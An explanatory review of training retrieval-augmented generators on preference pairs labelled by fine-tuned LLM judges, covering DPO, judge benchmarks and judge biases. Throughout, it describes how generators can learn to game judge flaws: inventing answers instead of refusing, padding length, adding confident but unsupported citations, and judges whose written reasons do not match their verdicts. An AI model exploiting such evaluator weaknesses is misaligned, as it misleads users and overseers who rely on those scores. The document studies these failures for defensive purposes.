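# Fine-tuned LLM judges as the source of preference pairs for retrieval-augmented generation, and the risks of optimising against them

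## How retrieval-augmented models are trained on preferences

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents for a question, and a language model, called the generator, receives both and writes the answer. Developers often train the generator further for this work, commonly by taking pairs of answers to the same question and adjusting the generator towards the better answer in each pair. People chose the better answer in the first systems of this kind, but other language models, known as judges, now do most of this labelling. Many developers fine-tune a judge (train it further on examples) specifically for this task.

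An LLM judge costs little to run and can label far more answers than people can. But the generator learns to produce the kinds of answers the judge labels as better, including those it labels wrongly.

### One question, from search to answer

Take an example from *Judge as A Judge* by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025): "What are the virulence factors of anthrax?" (Virulence factors are the substances with which a microbe causes disease.) The search component, or retriever, acts first. In the design of Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name, an encoder turns the question and every passage in the collection into vectors, and the retriever returns the passages whose vectors have the largest inner product with the question's vector. The collection was Wikipedia, cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words,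 and in training the generator got the top five or ten. Lewis and colleagues had the generator read the question with one passage at a time, and the system then combined the resulting predictions, giving more weight to passages that matched the question better. The standard design today is simpler: one prompt holds the question and all the retrieved passages, and the generator continues it with an answer. Tian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RIMS*, write the two steps like this (slightly simplified):

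$$\mathcal{K}_q = \mathcal{R}(q, \mathcal{K}; K), \qquad y \sim P_\theta(y \mid \text{Prompt}(q, \mathcal{K}_q))$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\mathcal{K}$ the document collection, $\mathcal{R}$ the retriever, $K$ the number of documents it returns, $\mathcal{K}_q$ those documents, $y$ the answer and $\theta$ the generator's parameters.

Fine-tuning the generator changes $\theta$ but not the retrieved passages $\mathcal{K}_q$. It can affect whether the generator finds the relevant passage among distractors, combines two passages correctly, adds claims that no passage supports, or indicates that the passages leave the question open. If the search returned five pages on the history of anthrax vaccination and none on the toxins, training on answers will not put the missing page into the prompt. The generator may still answer correctly from what it memorised earlier, but a reader cannot check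 such an answer against the documents. Lewis and colleagues measured 11.8% accuracy on Natural Questions, a standard question set, in cases where no retrieved document contained the answer.

Preference training of the generator does not change the retriever. If relevant documents are missing, the retriever needs to improve, and it can also be trained on feedback. In *Reward-RAG*, Nguyen, Chin and Tai (2024) had GPT-4o rate how relevant documents were to questions, trained a scoring model on the ratings, and used that model to fine-tune a retriever. The retriever's ranking score on Natural Questions rose from 41.7 to 60.0 out of 100.

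### Why reference answers are not enough

The obvious way to train the generator is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the exact reference answer that a dataset supplies for each question. Even for short answers, the results are mixed. *Stable-RAG* (2026) reports that plain supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score of Llama-3-8B, an open model, from 45.66 to 42.13 across three question sets and two retrievers. The score counts outputs that contain the reference string. Scores rose slightly on Natural Questions but fell by eight to ten points on TriviaQA.

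Long answers pose a different problem, because one question has many good answers. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer give the example "What causes traffic?" in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021). Training a model to copy one reference answer penalises all the other good ones.

One could instead let the generator write its own answer and reward it for overlap with the reference. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that both texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the anthrax question, the dataset's reference answer is "Bacillus anthracis", which names the bacterium but doesn't answer the question. The output "anthracis" scores 0.667 against this reference, while "lethal factor, edema factor and antiphagocytic factor" scores 0. Training on this reward would push the generator towards the useless one-word reply. This case is extreme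 because the reference is bad, but Krishna and colleagues found that ROUGE-L is a poor measure in general, since trivial baselines scored only a little below strong ones on long answers.

Training on comparisons requires only a judgment of which of two answers is better, so nobody has to write the ideal answer or find a formula for it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For RAG specifically, Tian and colleagues argue that training on comparisons should suffer less from noisy retrieved passages, because no single response is treated as the truth.

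Training on preference pairs does not always beat supervised imitation. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared several methods on LongFact, a test of long factual answers. Their supervised baselines recalled about 62 to 63% of the relevant facts, and a baseline trained on preference pairs recalled 62.8%. The main advantage of preference pairs is that they need no reference text, provided that someone can tell the better answer from the worse.

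That condition matters more for long answers than for short ones. To build their preferred answers, Tian and colleagues show the generator the correct answer, let it reason towards that answer, and keep only the responses that reach it. They use ordinary RAG outputs as the worse answers. This works when a program can compare a short final answer with the correct one. A question like "What causes traffic?" gives the program little to match, so someone has to read both answers.

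### People as the first judges

Two projects from before the current wave of chatbots set the pattern. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web through a text-only browser, collect quotations and write an answer with references. They gathered about 6,000 human demonstrations and about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose between two model-written answers. Almost all the questions came from a Reddit forum. They then trained a model on the comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted preference. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues take this as a sign that the comparisons were essential, since pure imitation should not be expected to pass 50%.

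Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built GopherCite at DeepMind from a model with 280 billion parameters. The system sent the question to Google Search and used the results to produce a claim with a verbatim supporting quotation. Raters marked whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, then chose which of two answers they preferred. The team used 33,242 rated pairs to train a scoring model with 7 billion parameters, which took the question, claim and quotation as input, but not the full documents. Reinforcement learning against its scores raised the share of first answers that raters found both plausible and supported from 50.4% to 60.9% on a subset of Natural Questions. The subset had 115 questions, so each figure is uncertain by about 7.5 points either way. They also used the score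 to make the system reply "I don't know" when no answer scored well enough.

Training improved how well GopherCite's quotations supported its answers, which is what the raters had checked, but it did not make the model more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions. A quotation can support an answer and still be false, or come from a work of fiction.

Both projects required quotations because it is far easier to check whether a quotation supports a claim than whether the claim is true. Nakano and colleagues noted a weakness in this approach. The training rewards a model for picking references that labelers find convincing, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly, and more capable models will probably be better at finding convincing references. This is part of the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI systems on tasks where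 the supervisor cannot reliably tell good output from bad without help. Proposed methods use other AI systems to provide that help. In debate, for example, models look for evidence on both sides of a claim and the supervisor decides between them.

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-4o for their relevance labels. Liu and colleagues go further by having a fine-tuned judge pick the best and worst of several sampled answers, then training the generator on the resulting pairs.

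A *preference pair* is two answers to the same question, one marked chosen and the other rejected. A *judge* is a language model that scores, compares or selects answers. A *reward model* is a judge that returns a single number for an answer. Developers usually train it on preference pairs, as in WebGPT and GopherCite.

### From verdicts to a loss

To train on verdicts one needs a link between "this answer is better" and a number. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each answer a hidden score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

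$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The prompt $x$ contains the question and the retrieved documents, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $r$ is the score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while an answer that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance.

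The older recipe has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model $r$ so that the observed verdicts become as probable as possible under this formula. Then they use reinforcement learning to make the generator produce answers with high $r$, minus a penalty, weighted by a constant $\beta$, for moving away from the model they started with. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the two stages collapse into one. For any score $r$, the generator that best solves the second stage has a known form, in which $r$ fixes how much more or less likely each answer becomes relative to the starting model. Solving for $r$ gives

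$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi$ is that best generator and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, which is too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same question. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula yields the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

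$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

This is the loss for one pair, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one (for "win" and "lose"). Training lowers the average loss over $\mathcal{D}$, the set of preference pairs. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the generator being trained assigns to the answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is now a frozen copy of the generator from before training. The difference $\Delta(y)$ is the answer's log-ratio, which is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the generator close to its starting point.

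Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and that after some training the chosen answer has a log-ratio of $+2$ and the rejected one $-1$. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as likely as at the start, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as likely. The margin inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.554$. Before training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, so training has lowered the loss. If the labels were swapped and nothing else changed, the margin would be $-0.3$ and the loss about 0.854, higher than at the start. The next training step would then push the generator back towards the answer originally labelled as rejected.

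The DPO formula does not account for whether a label is right. It weights each pair by how far the generator's current ordering disagrees with the label, and in the example that weight is 0.426 with the original labels and 0.574 with the swapped ones. If the generator had the order right and the judge had it wrong, the judge's label therefore pushes the generator in the wrong direction more strongly than a correct label would have pushed it in the right one.

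DPO removes the separate reward model, but when a judge has labelled the pairs, the judge's errors are already in $\mathcal{D}$ and still reach the generator. This qualifies a common argument for DPO. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends it partly because a reliable reward model is hard to train and a poor one can badly affect the result. Human labels have errors too. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) deals with pairs in which the preferred answer contains invented facts and won on style. Its remedy is to flip such pairs before training, using a second label for factual correctness, which helps only as far as that label is reliable.

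### Offline and online training

In *offline* training, the starting model writes the answers, the judge labels them once, and the generator trains on that fixed set of pairs, as in the standard DPO recipe. In *online* training, the generator keeps writing new answers and the judge scores them as training proceeds. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Nakano and colleagues used, makes answers more likely when they score better than expected, and limits how much each update can change the generator. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to one question, subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the above-average answers more likely.

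Wang and colleagues report a large advantage for online training. Their GRPO-trained system recalled 72.8% of the facts on LongFact, ten percentage points more than their DPO baseline. They attribute the gain to the wider exploration allowed by generating new answers during training. That may explain only part of the gap, because their reward counted how many key facts from the retrieved documents an answer covered, which is close to what fact recall measures.

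A judge's errors also affect the generator differently in the two modes. An offline set contains a fixed number of wrong labels, all on answers that the starting model wrote, and a person could in principle check the labels before training begins. Online, the judge scores answers unlike any it has scored before, and training moves the generator towards whichever score highest. This is partly why the generator is penalised for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues describe the penalty as keeping the generator close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. Nakano and colleagues added it to limit over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a rising score still means better answers.

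## What a judge must assess in an answer drawn from documents, and where judges err

A judge that labels answers for RAG training reads a question, the retrieved documents and usually two answers, then decides which answer is better. That decision depends on at least seven properties, and an answer can have some of them and lack the rest. For the anthrax question used earlier, the retriever might return two passages, one stating that anthrax toxin consists of protective antigen, lethal factor and edema factor, and the other that a capsule shields the bacterium from immune cells.

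An answer is *faithful* if the documents support everything it states, and *correct* if what it states is true. It is *relevant* if it addresses the question. The dataset's reference answer, "Bacillus anthracis", does not. An answer is *complete* if it covers everything essential, so one that lists the parts of the toxin but omits the capsule is incomplete. It is *concise* if it leaves out what the user did not ask for. *Citation support* requires each cited passage to support the claim it is cited for. An answer can be faithful as a whole and still cite the capsule passage for a claim about the toxin. *Proper refusal* means declining to answer if and only if the documents lack the answer.

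A judge can check faithfulness by reading the documents, but to check correctness it needs a reference answer, reliable documents or its own knowledge, which is often poor. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) compares judges' verdicts on short answers with and without retrieved passages. On PopQA, a question set with many little-known subjects, the open model Qwen-8B gave the right verdict on its own answers 44% of the time from memory and 88% with the passages.

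Judges also disagree about faithfulness. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, had four LLM judges label 2,400 answers to questions on criminal law. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.998 for whether an answer attempted the question, 0.771 for correctness against a reference answer, and 0.379 for faithfulness. The faithfulness figure is low partly because the judges called 86% of the attempted answers fully supported, so kappa attributes much of their 84.3% raw agreement to chance. But the judges also had to separate full from partial support claim by claim, which left more room for disagreement than the other labels did.

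### Four cases that separate the criteria

If the search finds only pages on vaccination and the generator lists the toxin's components from memory, the answer is correct but unfaithful. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) call this internal knowledge leakage in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, and count it as an error because the model was told to answer strictly from the documents. A judge that has memorised the same fact can easily miss the error, since nothing in the answer looks wrong.

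The reverse case is an answer that follows a wrong document. If the retrieved page misstates the law, a faithful summary of it is false. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, would count this summary as a good answer, because they treat the documents as the standard of truth. Franzone and colleagues added correctness as a separate criterion because an answer can rest on the retrieved passages and still reach the wrong legal conclusion. In practice, a judge may follow neither rule consistently. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, report that judges can fail to follow even a reference answer they are given, and attribute this to the judge's own knowledge. A judge might therefore grade by the documents on obscure subjects but override them with its own knowledge on familiar ones.

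Documents can also contradict each other. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024) created such conflicts in *RAG-RewardBench* by having GPT-4o write documents with false facts. Two opposite answers may then each have a supporting document, so a judge cannot choose between them by faithfulness. Jin and colleagues prefer the answer that states the true fact, so the judge must know the truth or find a way to tell which source is better.

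The last case is a question that the documents nearly answer. One of the legal questions is whether a court must release a juror who knows the defendant. According to the passage retrieved for it, a court *may* release someone who could not weigh the case fairly. A hasty reader could call the passage insufficient and refuse to answer, or could report a duty that the passage does not mention. Franzone and colleagues prefer to answer no, and to explain that the passage gives the court this power but does not state that the court has to use it.

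Passages that resemble a question without answering it often mislead generators. When Franzone and colleagues replaced the supporting passage with random ones, four generators correctly refused to answer 95% of the time. When the replacements were similar but unhelpful passages found by three common search methods, correct refusals fell to between 74% and 77%. Real retrievers are designed to return passages that resemble the question, and a judge reads the same misleading passages as the generator.

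### Why every verdict needs an order of priority

These properties conflict. A longer answer covers more but has more room for unsupported claims. A refusal contains nothing unfaithful but is useless if the documents include the answer. A judge that returns a single verdict has to resolve such conflicts, and whoever writes its instructions or training data decides how.

Xu and colleagues use a strict sequence. The judge first checks whether either answer is a refusal, and whether refusing was right. If both answers are substantive, the more faithful one wins. Ties go to the more complete answer, then to the more concise one. Franzone and colleagues start the same way but put correctness between faithfulness and completeness, and drop conciseness as too subjective for legal answers. Jin and colleagues had judges rate answers on several dimensions and combined each answer's ratings into one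 score, so strength on one dimension can make up for weakness on another.

The order in which criteria are applied affects what a model can learn from the resulting data. Franzone and colleagues applied their order to 3,600 comparisons, discarded the ties and kept 1,220 pairs. Whether to answer at all decided the preference in 957 of these, or 78%. Faithfulness decided 169 pairs, correctness 56 and completeness 38. A model trained on this set sees many examples of when to refuse, but almost none that distinguish a thorough answer from a thin one.

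### How ContextualJudgeBench tests judges

Xu and colleagues built ContextualJudgeBench to test whether judges can apply such an order of criteria. It has 2,000 pairs of answers in eight subsets of roughly 250. Two subsets pair a refusal with a substantive answer, one for questions the documents answer and one for questions they don't. The other six cover faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, each for question answering and for summaries. The two answers in a pair are meant to differ on one criterion and tie on the criteria that come before it in the order.

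Some pairs come from existing datasets in which people rated several answers. For others, the team had a language model write a refusal or an unfaithful answer, or damage a good answer in a specified way. In one faithfulness pair, about the first pick in the 2015 NBA draft, both answers name the right team, but one adds a claim about a 2018 pick that the documents do not support.

A judge that compares two answers in one prompt may change its verdict when their order is reversed. Xu and colleagues therefore run every pair in both orders and count the judge as right only if it picks the better answer both times. They call this measure *consistent accuracy*. Random guessing scores 25%, and always picking the first answer scores 0%, although it is right in half of the individual comparisons.

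A scalar reward model rates each answer separately, so the order of the answers cannot affect it and guessing scores 50%. Xu and colleagues tested no such models, but *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) later tested several on the same benchmark. The table shows selected results from both papers, in per cent.

| Judge | Chance | Answering is right | Refusing is right | All eight subsets |
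|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Compares two answers, in both orders* | | | | |
| o1 | 25 | 96.0 | 48.4 | 55.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25 | 92.0 | 52.0 | 51.9 |
| SFRJudge-70B | 25 | 87.6 | 32.4 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 45.8 |
| Skywork critic, 8B | 25 | 60.8 | 12.0 | 32.4 |
| *Scores each answer separately* | | | | |
| Skywork reward model, 8B | 50 | 92.8 | 8.0 | 59.4 |
| InternLM-2, 20B | 50 | 84.4 | 31.2 | 57.0 |

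The last column is not a single ranking. The Skywork reward model scores 59.4% and OpenAI's o1, the best of the judges that Xu and colleagues tested, scores 55.3%, but o1's score counts only the pairs it judged correctly in both orders. Xu and colleagues also report that o1 was right in at least one order for 68.3% of pairs. Those two shares add up to the sum of its accuracies in each order, so o1 was right in (55.3 + 68.3)/2, or about 62%, of its individual comparisons, where chance is 50%. By that measure, o1 is slightly ahead of the Skywork model.

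The two refusal columns matter more for training. The Skywork reward model picked correctly in 92.8% of the pairs where the documents held the answer, but in only 8.0% of those where they did not, which is far worse than guessing. In the remaining pairs without an answer in the documents, it scored the invented answer above the honest refusal. It has learned to score substantive answers above refusals whether or not the documents support an answer. Xu and colleagues suspect a more general *concreteness bias*, a tendency to favour answers with specific content.

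Training on such verdicts would make generators even more prone to answer when the evidence is missing. Zhang and colleagues gave 39 models the same questions with and without the necessary evidence, and most answered too readily. When it reasoned first, Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, answered 57% of the questions whose documents lacked the answer and refused only 2% of those whose documents contained it. A few models refused too readily, such as Olmo-3-7B, which answered 12% of the unanswerable questions and refused 48% of the answerable ones.

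Judges may reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations of six judges and decide whether each correct verdict rested on the intended criterion. When they counted only the verdicts that did, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. It fell most for completeness and conciseness, while judges mostly decided refusals and faithfulness for the right reasons. The size of the drop is uncertain because GPT-4o scores only 45.8% on the same benchmark.

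Several obvious remedies helped little. Telling the judge which single criterion to apply produced small gains, mainly on conciseness and on questions where refusing was right. A majority vote of three judges rarely beat the best of the three, because the judges agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Taking the most common of ten verdicts from the same judge did not help much either. Most judges also became less accurate as the documents grew longer. In the longest fifth of the benchmark, documents run from about 1,200 to 11,400 tokens (word pieces). Ten passages of 100 words, as Lewis and colleagues used in training, come to roughly 1,200 tokens, so ordinary RAG prompts fall in the range where judges do worst.

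OpenAI's o1 dates from 2024, so its 55.3% score does not show how well the frontier models of 2026 would do. The newer results, from Franzone and colleagues, cover only small open models. On 373 of the benchmark's pairs, models of up to 9 billion parameters that were not trained as judges scored between 54% and 62%, where guessing gives 50%. The most recent of them, Qwen3.5-9B, chose correctly in 82% of the pairs where answering was right but in only 20% of those where refusing was right. Each of those subsets has only about 50 pairs, but the imbalance is too large to be noise, and the 2025 results show one in the same direction. Reward models that Coman and colleagues trained on RAG answers score well on both kinds of pair, so the imbalance is not inevitable.

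### RAG-RewardBench and the trouble with comparing benchmarks

The other main benchmark, RAG-RewardBench, has 1,485 pairs. Jin and colleagues took questions from 18 datasets, retrieved documents with six search systems and had 24 models write the answers. Besides general helpfulness and harmlessness, the benchmark tests whether a judge can spot four problems specific to RAG: faulty reasoning across several documents, missing or excessive citations, answers that should have been refusals, and answers misled by false documents.

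Jin and colleagues tested 45 reward models, a term that in their paper includes judges that compare answers in words. They ran those judges in both orders and averaged the two accuracies, so guessing scores 50% for every model. The best, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, reached 78.3%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 70.0%, GPT-4o 69.2% and o1-mini 66.7%. On ContextualJudgeBench, the Skywork judge has a consistent accuracy of only 39.6%. The two tests use different answer pairs, but much of the gap could come from the scoring, because averaging gives some credit for a verdict that is correct in only one order and consistent accuracy gives none.

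Four language models labelled this benchmark: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Jin and colleagues discarded prompts on which the four gave inconsistent ratings. They then had a graduate-level annotator label 300 pairs, and those labels correlated with the benchmark's at 0.84. That is a reasonable check, but when GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini later compared the two answers directly instead of rating each one, they agreed with the panel's labels on only 69.2% and 59.5% of the pairs, even though both had been on the panel. Either the two ways of judging measure different things or the labels contain a lot of noise.

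The benchmark scores do help predict how well a reward model selects answers. Jin and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of several hundred questions that require facts from more than one document, and had seven reward models choose the best answer to each question. The models that scored higher on the benchmark's multi-document reasoning pairs tended to choose better answers, with an average correlation of 0.80.

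Results on refusal, however, do not carry over from one benchmark to the other. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored 8.0% on ContextualJudgeBench where refusing was right, but 70.5% on the corresponding subset of RAG-RewardBench. Guessing gives 50% on both, so the scoring rule cannot explain the gap. The more likely cause is how the pairs were built. ContextualJudgeBench pairs a refusal with an invented answer of about the same length. In RAG-RewardBench, both answers come from ordinary model outputs, and the better one may explain what is missing or ask for more information. A reward model could rank these correctly because one answer is more helpful, without having learned to value a refusal. To find out how a judge treats refusals, developers therefore need to test it on the kind of refusal their generator produces.

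### Position and length

Researchers had documented by 2023 that the order of two answers affects an LLM judge's verdict. The standard way to measure this is to swap the answers and count how often the verdict changes. Xu and colleagues found that Llama models lean towards the first answer and OpenAI's models towards the second. The strength of the bias also varies between models. OffsetBias, a fine-tuned judge with 8 billion parameters, was right in both orders on 32.6% of pairs and in at least one order on 73.1%, so its verdict depended on the order for about 40% of pairs. By the same calculation, o1's verdict depended on the order for 13%.

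*CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tests 26 judges, including models trained to reason, on programming tasks and finds that all of them are still sensitive to changes such as the order of the answers. The tasks are not RAG, but they use the same comparison format.

If developers shuffle the answers, position bias mostly adds random errors to the labels, which weaken training but don't push it in a particular direction. If one kind of answer always comes first, such as the newer model's output, the bias becomes a consistent preference for that kind. Developers can discard pairs whose verdict flips when the order is swapped, but this catches only some of the errors. In the figures above, o1 was wrong in both orders on about 32% of pairs, and swapping would not reveal those errors.

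Length bias means favouring an answer for being longer. Xu and colleagues sorted pairs by the difference in length and found that judges did well when the better answer was longer and did poorly when the worse answer was longer by 128 tokens or more. The effect is clearest in the conciseness subset for question answering, where the better answers average 116 tokens and the worse ones 281. Only 15.3% of o1's verdicts there were right in both orders, below the 25% expected from guessing. In RAG training, this bias would reward answers that repeat themselves or copy in extra material from the documents.

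The direction of the bias depends on how the judge produces its verdict. Franzone and colleagues scored answers by the probability that a language model assigns to the whole text. Each additional word multiplies the score by a number below one, so long answers tend to get low scores. Most models they tested this way were right in more than 80% of the conciseness pairs for question answering but in 40% or fewer of the completeness pairs. Such a judge would reward clipped answers, and it would also reward refusals for being short. In the legal data, the preferred refusals average 12 tokens, while the unsupported answers paired with them average 104.

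Average scores can hide even cruder biases. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, Ministral-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model with no further training, had an overall accuracy of 54.2%, which looks merely weak. But it was right on every question whose answer was "Yes" and on only 0.3% of those whose answer was "No".

### Preference for its own or related models' text

*Self-preference* means that a judge rates text from its own model, or a closely related one, higher than the text deserves. Panickssery and colleagues described it in 2024. It is difficult to measure because the judge's own answers may deserve their high scores, or the judge may score every model's answers leniently.

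*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) illustrates the problem with a small pilot on questions that the documents only partly cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 and then Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers, written by Haiku and a Llama model. With Sonnet, the stronger judge, the measured rate of claims added beyond the documents rose from 0.25 to 0.56 for Haiku's answers and from 0.26 to 0.41 for Llama's. Because both rates rose, most of the change looks like general leniency in Haiku's judging. The larger rise for Haiku's own answers fits self-preference, but the two models also write differently, and the pilot cannot separate these explanations. Haiku's verdicts put one model narrowly ahead overall, while Sonnet's left the two indistinguishable. Both judges are Claude models, so comparing them would not reveal a preference they share.

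*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* reports accuracy figures that suggest a judge may miss a generator's mistakes because it shares the same false memories. Without documents, Qwen-8B gave the right verdict on 44% of its own PopQA answers, while Llama-8B, a model of the same size from another family, was right on 68% of them. When the two judged answers by a large Llama model, the gap nearly vanished, at 61% and 64%. With documents, both reached 88% on Qwen-8B's answers, so the documents seem to remove most of the disadvantage. The evidence for shared false memories is mixed, however, because a larger Qwen judge scored 65% on the same answers.

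For RAG answers, this kind of overlap matters most when the generator adds a claim from its training data. A judge related to the generator may accept the claim as familiar without checking it against the documents. If developers sample answers from several models, a judge with self-preference will also label more answers from related models as chosen, and the generator will learn the style and unsupported claims of those answers.

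### Deference to citations and an authoritative tone

A direct test of whether judges defer to citations would take two identical answers, add a reference that supports nothing to one of them, and count how often the judge picks the answer with the reference. The RAG benchmarks offer only indirect evidence. To make some of the conciseness pairs, Xu and colleagues had a language model insert direct quotations from the documents into a good answer without changing its substance. Judges mostly did badly on this subset, and GPT-4o chose correctly in both orders only 12.9% of the time. But the quotations also made the answers longer, so length bias may explain some or all of the effect.

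RAG-RewardBench shows that judges are poor at checking citations, a skill they need before we can defer to them. Their accuracy was on average 10% lower on citation pairs than on general helpfulness, and the top-ranked judge fell from 85.9% to 68.1%. CodeJudgeBench found a parallel problem in programming, where misleading comments in the code changed judges' verdicts. A comment is a claim about the code, much as a citation is a claim about a source, and judges could check both but often seem not to.

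The effect of tone is harder to isolate because confident answers usually also contain more specifics. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) cites several recent evaluations in which small changes to the wording of the prompt or the answer changed verdicts considerably, so tone probably has some effect. A generator trained on such verdicts could learn to write confident sentences with a reference after each, whether or not the cited passage supports them. Nakano and colleagues had a similar concern about human labelers.

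## How a judge is fine-tuned and what its labels teach it

Developers fine-tune a judge on examples that each contain a question, one or more answers, and a label giving the correct verdict. If the judge is to check faithfulness, each example also includes the retrieved documents. The labels can come from people, a stronger model, errors that developers plant in good answers, or agreement among the judge's own verdicts. The judge also learns any mistakes in its labels, and it may learn nothing about properties the labels don't cover.

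### Labels from people

WebGPT and GopherCite used human comparisons to train scalar reward models, which are language models with a small added output layer that returns a score. These models are fast because they generate no text, but they give no reasons for their scores. A *generative* judge instead writes an assessment of the answers and then names the better one.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, trained both kinds from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same human-labelled pairs. Human labels show which answer is better but contain no reasoning to imitate, so their generative judge, Con-J, learns from reasoning the model writes itself. For each pair of answers, the untrained model writes eight verdicts with reasons, and the human label shows which verdicts are right. A right verdict and a wrong one on the same two answers then form a pair for DPO.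 If all eight verdicts agree, they can't form such a pair, so the team also tells the model which answer is better, once truthfully and once falsely, and has it write a verdict to match each time.

The loss is the DPO loss given earlier, with the right verdict in place of the chosen answer and the wrong verdict in place of the rejected one. Ye and colleagues add a small term that directly raises the probability of the right verdict. The table shows the percentage of new pairs on which each judge agreed with human labels in three tasks, none of which is a RAG task.

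| Judge | Text creation | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no judge training | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Trained only to imitate right verdicts | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Con-J, trained on right and wrong verdicts | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Scalar reward model | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4o, no judge training | 55.6 | 74.8 | 68.1 |

Training the judge to imitate correct verdicts barely helped. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because correct verdicts on different questions share most of their wording. In one, the judge may find a logical error in the first answer and choose the second, while in another it finds the error in the second and chooses the first. A model trained to imitate both can learn the shared wording without learning to find the error. DPO compares two verdicts on the same answers, so the loss falls only if the judge learns what distinguishes them.

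The comparison with the scalar model is much closer, and only the difference on text creation is statistically significant. The stronger argument for written reasons comes from an experiment with biased data. Ye and colleagues took maths problems, rewrote some of the training pairs so that the correct answer was the wordier one, and tested the judges on pairs where the wrong answer was wordier. They repeated the experiment with a formatting bias. The biases affected Con-J less than the scalar model. A version of Con-J that gave verdicts without reasons did clearly worse than the full version once more than a third of the training pairs had the length bias, or a fifth had the formatting bias. The reasons made no difference on ordinary test pairs. Written reasons therefore seem to protect a judge against flaws in its training data, which is useful when those flaws are unknown.

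The reasons do not always explain the verdict. In one test problem, soldiers must lay a 2,000-metre line in five days. They average 350 metres a day for the first three days, and the task is to find how much they must lay on each of the last two. One answer gives 700 metres and the other gives the correct figure, 475. Con-J chose 475, but its explanation called the first answer accurate and compared the two on presentation. When GPT-4o rated verdicts from successive stages of training, the reasons became more correct but less consistent with the chosen answer. Ye and colleagues suspect this happens because the human labels apply only to the final choice. Someone who audits a judge by reading its explanations may therefore not learn what decided the verdict.

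### Labels from a stronger model

A stronger model can write the reasoning that human labels lack. It can also supply the label itself, which carries more risk.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, took labelled pairs of answers from existing datasets and used GPT-4o only to write the reasoning. GPT-4o judged each pair in both orders, and the team kept a verdict only if it matched the label both times. They first trained their 32-billion-parameter judge to imitate about 20,000 of these verdicts. The partly trained judge then wrote several verdicts of its own on the pairs GPT-4o had failed. The team used the dataset labels to sort these verdicts into correct and incorrect, and trained the judge with DPO on pairs of the two.

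On RewardBench, a general test of judges, the fine-tuned judge scored 92.7%, compared with 86.7% for GPT-4o. The judge could outperform GPT-4o, its teacher, because its training used the dataset labels, not GPT-4o's opinion, to determine which verdicts were right. DPO again accounted for most of the improvement. DPO alone raised a ready-made chat model's score from 87.0% to 91.8%, while imitation alone, starting from the untuned base model, reached 87.7%.

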